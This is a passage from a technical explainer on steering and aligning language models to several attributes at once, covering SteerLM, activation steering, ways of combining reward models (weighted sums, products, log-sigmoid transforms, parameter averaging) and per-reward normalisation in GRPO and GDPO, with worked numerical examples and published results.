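The factor $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the response, and $P(a \mid x,y)$ is the reward model's probability that the response has the requested scores. The target is therefore the ordinary model with extra weight on responses that fit the request. It has the same form as the ideal RLHF policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$, with $\log P(a \mid x,y)$ in place of $r/\beta$. In effect, each request has its own reward, highest for the responses that match it.

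The reward model outputs a number such as 3.2 for each attribute, while the formula needs a probability for each whole-number rating. Wang and colleagues get one from the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. They divide the predicted rating by 4 to get $r$ and set

$$\alpha = 24r, \qquad \beta = 24 - \alpha$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The curve has mean $r$, and they chose the total of 24 to match the distribution of the training data. A predicted rating of 3 gives $r = 0.75$, $\alpha = 18$ and $\beta = 6$, and the curve's standard deviation is about 0.35 rating points. The probability of each rating is the area under the part of the curve that belongs to it. If each part contains the values that round to that rating, the results are:

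| Predicted rating | $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 18, 6 | 8.6% | 85.5% | 5.9% |
| 3.5 | 21, 3 | 0.2% | 43.6% | 56.2% |

If the user asks for a 4, the target policy multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 56.2/5.9, or nearly ten. If the user asks for a 3, it roughly halves those odds. An ordinary reward can't shift the odds in opposite directions depending on the request, because a higher reward always makes a response more likely.

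As with the ideal RLHF policy, nobody can compute the target directly. Training instead begins with a copy of the original SteerLM model, $Q'$. For each of 20,000 prompts, $Q'$ writes ten responses to the request, and each gets a weight

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}$$

Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for the fact that the samples came from $Q'$ and not from the target. The weights are then rescaled to $w'_i$, which add up to one. For the model in training, $Q_\theta$, the ratios $Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)/Q'(y_i \mid a,x)$ are rescaled in the same way to give $b'_i$. The gradient of the loss is

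$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_i (w'_i - b'_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)$$

Suppose there are three responses instead of ten, with predicted ratings of 3.5, 3.0 and 3.0, and the request is for a 4. If $P(y_i \mid x)/Q'(y_i \mid a,x)$ is the same for all three, the rescaled weights are 0.83, 0.09 and 0.09. At the start $Q_\theta$ equals $Q'$, so each $b'_i$ is one third. The first response is pushed up by 0.49 and the other two are pushed down by 0.25 each. Responses that fit the request poorly now lose probability, which never happens in the original SteerLM. The pushes shrink as $b'$ approaches $w'$ and reach zero when $b'$ equals $w'$. A second round then repeats the procedure with samples from the improved model.

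The correction for $Q'$ could outweigh the difference in ratings when responses are long. If each token of a 300-token response is just 1 per cent more likely under the ordinary model than under $Q'$, the ratio is about 20. The rescaling also makes the weights of the ten responses add up to one, so if all ten miss the request badly, training may still strongly promote the least bad of them.

Wang and colleagues trained on a single request, which set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4 and complexity and verbosity to 2. The MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 for the original method to 8.24 after one round and 8.28 after two. These gains in quality are small, and they don't measure whether the model now follows other requests more closely, which was the reason for changing the method.

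### Correlated attributes and rare requests

The scores in a request may not work as independent controls, because some attributes are closely correlated in the data. In HelpSteer2, a newer set of 21,362 responses each rated by at least three annotators, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943. Once a response's correctness is known, its helpfulness typically varies by only about 0.4 points around the predicted value. A model asked for a helpful but incorrect answer therefore has almost no examples to learn from. Verbosity has a correlation of just 0.06 with helpfulness, so a user can change it with less risk to the rest of the answer.

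Correlated attributes can still carry separate information. When Wang and colleagues left helpfulness out of the original HelpSteer training, the TruthfulQA score rose from 0.561 to 0.575, but the MT-Bench score fell to 7.17. Leaving out correctness lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.92 and made the answers more complex.

Most users want responses that are among the best on several measures at once, but a typical dataset contains few of them. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Rewards-in-Context* with a method closely related to SteerLM. They score each training response with m reward models, rescale every reward to mean zero and standard deviation one, and write the results into the prompt to one decimal place. After fine-tuning, they ask the model for the maximum on every reward except one, which they set at random. They then discard generated responses that fall below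 a threshold, such as the 70th percentile of the data, on all m rewards, and fine-tune again on the rest together with the best of the original data.

Rewards-in-Context also converts a user's priorities into a request. The user gives each reward a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one. Simply asking for a fraction $w_i$ of each reward's range works badly, because a user who cares equally about two rewards would be asking for mediocre values of both. Yang and colleagues derive better rules from an optimisation problem, and their default is

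$$\text{requested fraction of the range} = \min(1,\; m\,w_i)$$

With two rewards and equal weights, the model is asked for the maximum of both. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is asked for the maximum of the first and a value 40 per cent of the way up the range of the second. The model may not be able to reach both maxima, but it learns from the second round of fine-tuning what responses that come close look like.

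In tests on a helpful assistant and on summaries of Reddit posts, this method gave better trade-offs between pairs of rewards than a baseline that used reinforcement learning on weighted sums, and it took about 10 per cent of the GPU time. It also needs only one model for all sets of weights, whereas the baseline trains a new one for each. However, if the reward models learned from comparisons, their zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, and rescaling over the whole dataset doesn't remove that difference. A requested reward of 1.5 could then be easy to reach on one prompt and impossible on another.

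### Changing activations instead

A different line of work leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. In the simplest version, researchers average the activations for text with an attribute, subtract the average for text without it, and add the resulting vector while the model writes. For several attributes they add several vectors:

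$$h' = h + \sum_k c_k v_k$$

The vectors can interfere with each other. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found that in a small Llama model the vectors for "concise" and "expert" partly cancel (cosine similarity −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" overlap (0.46).

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train the vectors to be nearly perpendicular, which limits the interference. Their method, MAT-Steer, also trains a gate for each attribute, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the attribute's vector to add at each token. They trained it on 500 good and 500 bad HelpSteer responses per attribute and had GPT-4o rate the outputs on all five attributes. Its average rating beat that of supervised fine-tuning on 60 per cent of prompts and that of DPO on 63 per cent. However, they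 counted ratings of 3 or 4 as good for every attribute, including verbosity and complexity, so longer and more complex answers raised the average even if users didn't want them.

ORBIT requires no training. It finds the directions for the chosen attributes and checks, at each token, which attributes the activation points away from. It then rotates the relevant part of the activation towards those attributes, keeping its length, and leaves the rest unchanged. Ghasemi and colleagues compared it with MAT-Steer and another trained method, MSRS, on Llama 3 8B. They aimed to raise helpfulness and coherence while lowering verbosity, and GPT-4o rated 500 answers from 0 to 4 using HelpSteer's guidelines.

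| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

Both trained methods made the answers less helpful and less coherent, and MAT-Steer made them wordier although it was supposed to make them less wordy. ORBIT did no harm, but it changed verbosity by only a fifth of a point and did not change helpfulness. ORBIT's developers ran the competing methods themselves, so someone with more experience of those methods might get better results from them.

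Tone seems much easier to steer. On a scale of 0 to 10, ORBIT raised a smaller Llama model's casualness from 1.5 to 8.2 and cut its expert tone from 7.3 to 1.4, though coherence dropped from 95 to 84 out of 100. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a larger drop in coherence when it tested activation steering on five kinds of behaviour. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 when the researchers described the behaviour in the prompt, and relevance to the topic fell by nearly half. Activation steering takes little compute to try, but these results give little reason to prefer it to training on ratings for qualities such as helpfulness.

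### Who sets the values

SteerLM lets users ask for toxic or violent text. Dong and colleagues see legitimate uses for this, such as writing villains in games and safety testing. They suggest that an operator could let users control only some attributes unless those users show an acceptable reason for controlling more. They would rather give developers explicit control over a model's values than fix values that developers cannot change.

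Users can pick a level for each attribute, but the people who built the dataset decided which attributes exist and what each level means. Adding a new attribute requires new ratings and another round of training. HelpSteer's annotators all lived in the United States, and Wang and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may have different ideas of what is helpful. Most users will probably never change the default levels, so somebody at the company still chooses for them. The HelpSteer2 team, for example, lowered the default verbosity and complexity from 4 to 2 because they judged the answers better that way.

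Whoever writes the rest of the prompt can also influence the attributes that SteerLM's scores are meant to control. The scores enter the network through the same input as the conversation, so a long conversation in a different style may outweigh them. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that has separate inputs for control and conversation from the start of pretraining. A separate network reads a list of desired and undesired features, and the part that writes text can read its output but cannot alter it. The list draws on 844 features taken from another model's internal activations, so the developers did not have to choose a few attributes in advance. In their tests, this control kept working under adversarial prompts that defeated both prompting and activation steering on comparable open models.

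## Combining rewards by sums and products

SteerLM leaves the trade-off between attributes to whoever writes the request. Most other methods settle it before training, with a formula that turns the m rewards of a response into one number. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such linear formulas as by far the most popular choice for decision problems with several objectives. They are easy to use because the policy can train on $R$ as if it came from a single reward model. The weights sometimes have an obvious meaning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the prices per kilo and the sum is the value of everything mined. Weights for helpfulness and harmlessness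 can't be set this way, because neither has a market price.

### A wide spread outweighs a large weight

A reward's influence on the sum depends on its weight multiplied by how much the reward varies. This variation differs greatly between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that the typical gap between a better and a worse response is 4 to 10 points for a Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM.

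Suppose a developer adds these two rewards. Response A leads by 0.5 on Skywork, a tiny margin for that model, and response B leads by 0.10 on ArmoRM, a large margin for that one. With equal weights, A wins easily. Even if ArmoRM gets four times the weight of Skywork (0.8 to 0.2), A still wins by 0.10 to 0.08, so ArmoRM can hardly affect the result.

The common remedy is to standardise each reward over a fixed dataset of responses, as Yang and colleagues did for Rewards-in-Context. With mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the sum becomes

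$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu_i}{s_i} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}\, r_i \;-\; \text{a constant}$$

Standardising the rewards is therefore another way of choosing their weights. If the standard deviations are 5 for Skywork and 0.05 for ArmoRM, A's lead on Skywork shrinks to 0.1 and B's lead on ArmoRM grows to 2, so B wins when the standardised rewards have equal weights.

The new weights depend on the dataset, though. Take a safety check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If half the responses in the dataset fail, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a failure scores two standardised points lower than a pass. If only one in a hundred fails, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a failure scores about ten points lower. A developer might well want a larger penalty for rare failures, but it would be better to choose it deliberately.

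Standardising a reward over a dataset divides it by a standard deviation that also includes arbitrary shifts in the reward's zero point between prompts. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt and its zero point has a standard deviation of 3 between prompts, the standard deviation over the whole dataset is about 3.2. Dividing by 3.2 leaves the reward with less than a third of its intended influence on the choice between two responses. Normalising each reward within the group of responses sampled for a prompt avoids this, but has its own side effects.

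### A case that no weights can solve

Even with well-scaled rewards, a weighted sum can reject a response that many people would choose. Suppose a user needs a short program and an explanation of it, and a developer scores answers on each need from 0 to 10. Answer A is excellent code with no explanation (10, 0). Answer B is a clear explanation of code that doesn't run (0, 10). Answer C is passable on both (4, 4).

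With weight $w$ on the first need, the totals are $10w$ for A, $10(1-w)$ for B and 4 for C. The larger of the first two is never below 5, so C cannot win for any $w$. If C had scored (6, 6), it would have won for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes the same problem in its mining example. The owner may prefer a site with some of each mineral, to keep different clients happy, even though, whatever the prices, one of the single-mineral sites is worth more.

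But a policy can vary its answers. If it gives A half the time and B half the time, its average scores are (5, 5), which beats C on both needs. Always answering C is therefore a worse policy by average reward, and the weighted sum correctly rules it out.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, for problems with finitely many states and actions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one average reward without lowering another. When policies can randomise, as a language model does when it samples its responses, the achievable combinations of average rewards form a convex shape with flat faces, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of those rewards with positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, maximising weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

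The weights still give poor control over which mixture the policy ends up with. At $w = 0.5$, always choosing A, always choosing B and every mixture of the two all score 5. At $w = 0.51$, the best policy always chooses A. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues recommend instead minimising the largest weighted shortfall of any reward from its best achievable value.

The KL penalty replaces the jump with a gradual change. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy at equal weights gives A and B 42 per cent each and C 16 per cent. Raising $w$ to 0.6 raises the probability of A to 79 per cent. This is still a large response to a small change in the weights, but a stronger penalty makes the change more gradual.

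### Scoring the average or scoring each answer

The user who wanted a working program with an explanation gets only one answer, which under the half-and-half policy is either code without an explanation or an explanation of broken code. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable needs a formula that scores each answer before any averaging. The last column below uses a transform that flattens high rewards, where 3 counts as good enough on each need.

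| Answer | Equal-weight sum | Minimum | Product | Sum after log-sigmoid transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3.05 |
| B (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3.05 |
| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 | −0.63 |

All three non-linear formulas choose C. If we instead took the minimum of the average scores (5, 5), it would be 5, and the half-and-half policy would beat C again. A weighted sum gives the same result whether we average the scores before or after combining them, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

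Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give examples of when each order is appropriate. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and average delay, so it should average first. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about that one outcome, so the formula should apply to each outcome before averaging. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* adds that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be unethical even if the averages look good.

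For a chatbot, the cost of generating text is like the video example, because one long answer and one short one cost about as much as two of medium length. Safety is more like the patient's case, since a dangerous answer does harm however safe the next one is. It is less clear which comparison fits when the two scores stand for two groups of users. Alternating between A and B then gives each group 5 on average instead of 4, but is useless to each group half the time.

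Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need both. For example, a worker can be harmed by a single large dose of a toxic substance or by a low average dose over years. They know of no standard method that optimises for both timescales at once.

A formula that combines the rewards for each response fits easily into RLHF, because each response still gets one number. Applying a non-linear formula to the average rewards is harder, because the value of a response then depends on what else the policy writes. The best-known example is maximising the lowest average reward.

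### The log-sigmoid transform

The transform in the table's last column comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. They start from what the policy should do. Call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a fixed reference response, and suppose the aim is to sample from the reference model's responses with extra weight on good ones:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

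Much as in SteerLM 2.0, this is the ideal RLHF policy for a reward $u$ equal to the logarithm of $P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$, and Bradley-Terry supplies that probability:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of the reference response. With several rewards, the aim is a response that is good in every respect. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

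$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The sum therefore behaves like a logical AND. In the earlier example of two responses that scored the same under a plain sum, the chance of being good on both qualities is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45 for the unbalanced one. At $\beta = 1$, training now favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

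The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, the probability that the response loses to the reference. For the unbalanced response the slopes are 0.01 and 0.55, so a small improvement on the weak quality raises the combined reward 55 times as much as the same improvement on the strong one. The flattening at high $z$ also removes most of the incentive to improve a quality that is already strong. Going from a 99 per cent win rate to 99.9 per cent now raises the odds of a response by about 1 per cent, instead of tenfold.

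The transform's effect depends on the reference level. In the example with A, B and C, a reference level of 3 makes C about 11 times as likely as A to be good on both needs. With a level of 10, all the low scores fall on the straight part of the curve, so the transformed sum acts much like a plain one and A beats C again. Wang and colleagues use the reference levels in place of weights. If one reward has a low level, it soon flattens out and training concentrates on the others.

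The independence assumption can fail. If half the labellers find an answer unhelpful and the same half find it incorrect, the probability that it is both helpful and correct is 0.5. The formula gives 0.25 because it counts the same objection twice. A developer who includes several overlapping rewards for one quality would give that quality too much weight, whether multiplying the rewards or summing them.

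Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, using reward models of 220 million parameters. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best of nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. This is fair to the baseline because standardising the rewards would only have changed the weights. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities.

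The transformed sum won more often than the baseline at every distance from the starting model. It also won when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses. They attribute its advantage close to the starting model mainly to the AND effect, since over-optimisation has had little chance to set in there. Further away, the baseline's win rate fell and the gap became much larger. In separate tests on one reward at a time, the transform also reduced the use of two easy ways to raise rewards, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

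The transformed sum could be expected to have some advantage, because a response had to be good on both qualities to win and the transformed sum, unlike the weighted sum, aims for this. The larger reward model had also learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes. Still, the results on single rewards suggest that flattening high rewards helps even when there is nothing to combine. It needs a sensible reference, however. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than no transform.

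### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product of two rewards in the safety training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it as a replacement for training that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. One reward model scores how helpful a response is, $h$, and another scores how well it complies with the safety policy, $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

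$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$, and a borderline one has an intermediate value. The helpfulness score counts both direct help with the request and indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives.

Suppose a user asks a question whose full answer would be dangerous. The scores below are invented, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 in the sum.

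| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| General guidance without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The weighted sum gives the dangerous answer the highest reward. Lowering the weight on helpfulness to 0.5 would fix this case, but it would also raise the reward for the bare refusal to 0.55, close to the 0.80 for the guidance. The product gives the dangerous answer zero reward and the refusal a small one. With the product, making a response more helpful doesn't increase its reward while $s$ is zero, and making an unhelpful response safer increases its reward only slightly.

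A product needs scores with a fixed zero, such as scores from 0 to 1. Raw Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, and two negative ones would multiply to a positive number. But the units of each score don't affect how a product ranks responses. Doubling every helpfulness score doubles every product and keeps the responses in the same order, whereas it can change their order under a sum. A developer who wants safety to count for more can raise the safety score to a power, as in $h \cdot s^2$.

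The log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of a product of probabilities, so if $h$ and $s$ were those probabilities, the two formulas would rank responses to the same prompt identically. They train a model differently, though, because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. The sum therefore strongly rewards improving a terrible response to a bad one, while the plain product scores both close to zero and barely rewards the improvement.

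Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with safe completions was safer on prompts where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe as the other model on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. Yuan and colleagues also had human reviewers who hadn't been shown OpenAI's policy compare the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

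| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Results worsened only on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the automatic grader flagged slightly more violations, although these were probably less severe.

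This is good evidence for the approach as a whole, but weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores. The new training also included example answers in three styles (direct answer, safe completion and refusal with alternatives) and, unlike refusal training, gave credit for indirect help. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a model on a weighted sum of the same two scores. A sum that put enough weight on safety and gave the same credit for indirect help might have produced much of the improvement.

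### Weights that depend on the prompt

Another way to address the limits of fixed weights is to vary them by prompt. Safety should matter a lot when the prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when it asks for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built the reward model ArmoRM this way. It predicts ratings on 19 attributes, and a small network called the gate takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 weights that add up to one.

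Most of the 19 ratings rise with the length of the response, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that the ratings share. The developers therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then train only the gate, using the Bradley-Terry loss on pairwise comparisons. The loss multiplies ArmoRM's reward by a scale factor that started at 100, which probably explains why ArmoRM's raw rewards are so much smaller than Skywork's.

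ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose network it reused. Most of the gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and the hard chat questions (65.1 to 76.8). The developers credit both the attribute ratings and the gate, but their comparison can't separate the two because it includes no version with fixed weights. Later work has also used ArmoRM as a source of test rewards. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of ArmoRM's 19 outputs in weighted sums.

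For any single prompt, ArmoRM's reward is still a weighted sum. Even if the gate learned that a request for explained code needs both code and explanation, ArmoRM would still rank C below A or B.

A more flexible option is to learn the formula. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) do this for several easily obtained rewards that are all imperfect proxies for one goal. They collect a small set of scores or rankings for the true goal and fit either a weighted sum or a small neural network that takes the proxies as inputs. For rankings they use the Plackett-Luce loss. A response can score higher on every proxy and still be worse, so they allow formulas in which a higher reward sometimes lowers the total. This makes sense for proxies of one goal but would be odd for separate goals that people want for their own sake, because more of one should never count against a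 response.

### Mixing trained models instead of rewards

A weighted sum needs a new training run for each set of weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid this by training one model per reward from the same starting point and then averaging the models' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full list of parameters of the model trained on reward $i$. A user with new priorities only needs new values of $\lambda_i$. This is surprising because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues propose that it works because fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's parameters only slightly, and when the changes are small, the averaged model earns at least the average of the separate models' rewards.

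They tested this with LLaMA-7B and two rewards for summaries. They measured how far each method's set of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging, which took two training runs, did about as well as a series of separate runs on weighted sums. It scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

Later results are less favourable. According to *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), the average can do badly on every reward if the separate models differ too much. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, found that setting each $\lambda_i$ to the user's weight for that reward lost up to 24.7 per cent of the achievable value on a summarisation task. The best mixture also differed between safe and risky prompts. Their method uses a gate that sets the mixture separately at each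 layer, depending on the text. It beat Rewarded Soups on all three of their tasks, but separate training on weighted sums did better than the gated method on one of them, a helpful assistant with three rewards.

Kong and colleagues also argue that weighted sums cannot reach some of the best trade-offs. This does not contradict the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, because the theorem covers all possible policies, while a merged model is limited to mixtures of its parts, which can leave gaps. A developer could fill a gap, in terms of average rewards, by choosing at random between two of the models for each request.

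There is also an exact way to combine the separate models. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, multiply their probabilities instead of averaging their parameters. If each model $\pi_i$ is the ideal policy for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_i \lambda_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

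The right-hand side is the ideal policy for the weighted sum with weights $\lambda_i$. With the three answers from before and equal weights, the product gives A and B 42 per cent each and C 16 per cent, the same as training on the sum would. The product takes more compute than an averaged model, because every model has to run on every response, while an averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Exact sampling is also infeasible, as with any ideal policy, so in practice a program approximates the product, for instance by multiplying the probabilities one token at a time.

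## Normalising several rewards during reinforcement learning

GRPO turns the chosen rewards and weights into advantages. Developers usually add up each response's rewards and use GRPO to normalise the totals. With several rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase differences the developer wanted to keep and can cancel a weight the developer set.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, demonstrates the problem with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, so that each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.707, and the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. A response that meets both requirements therefore gets no more credit than a response that meets one.

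| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1, 1 | −1.414, 1.414 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Responses with different strengths can also get the same total. A correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer of acceptable length both score 1, and GRPO treats them identically. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that the same thing happens with continuous scores, because a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total once the other responses in the group are fixed.

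### Normalising each reward first

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps. Write $r_{k,j}$ for reward $k$ of response $j$. GDPO first normalises each reward within the group of $G$ responses to a prompt, then takes the weighted sum:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k A_{k,j}$$

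When the totals are 0 and 2, the better response is ahead on both rewards. Each contributes 0.707, which gives the 1.414 in the table. The last step normalises over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A_j = \frac{A_j - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The advantages in each group already sum to zero, so this step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. It stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and it preserves the two-to-one ratio between the cases in the table. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge.

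A group of four answers to a mathematics problem shows what else changes.

| Answer | Correct | Short enough | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO ranks A above B and C because only one answer in this group is correct, while two are short enough. Rare outcomes get more weight, as they do when standardising over a dataset. If a share $p$ of the group passes a yes-or-no test, the gap between passing and failing becomes about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So GDPO still uses a weighted sum, but it resets the weights for every prompt.

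The rule is also symmetric, so a length limit that 15 of 16 responses meet gets the same weight as a correctness test that only one of 16 passes. This causes problems late in training.

Different rewards can still collapse into the same advantage under GDPO. Suppose three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Normalising each reward separately gives two sets of non-zero advantages, but they are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every response gets zero, just as under GRPO. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, which is true only of each reward taken separately.

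### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four responses per prompt. One reward was 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the right format. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how closely the model's calls matched the correct ones. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

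| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2 per cent with GRPO to 40.9 with GDPO, and format barely changed.

Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation distinguishes reward totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained this way never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. When the responses in a group tie on correctness, the division scales up their small differences in format. Without it, those differences stay small compared with the differences in correctness elsewhere in the batch. This suggests that GDPO may do better partly because it gives format more weight, which a developer could also do by hand.

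The mathematics experiment used 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. It had two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME 2024, a hard competition, with the share of answers over the token limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
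| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

The paper's headline gains on AIME, 6.3 points for the smallest model and 2.3 for Qwen3, are relative to GRPO. None of the three models was more accurate on AIME after training than before. Training made their answers much shorter, and GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO in the process. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem. GDPO usually scored higher on the four other mathematics benchmarks, though GRPO was slightly better in four of the twelve comparisons.

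GRPO also became unstable with the smallest model. After about 400 steps, its correctness reward began to fall and its longest responses got longer, while GDPO kept improving on both.

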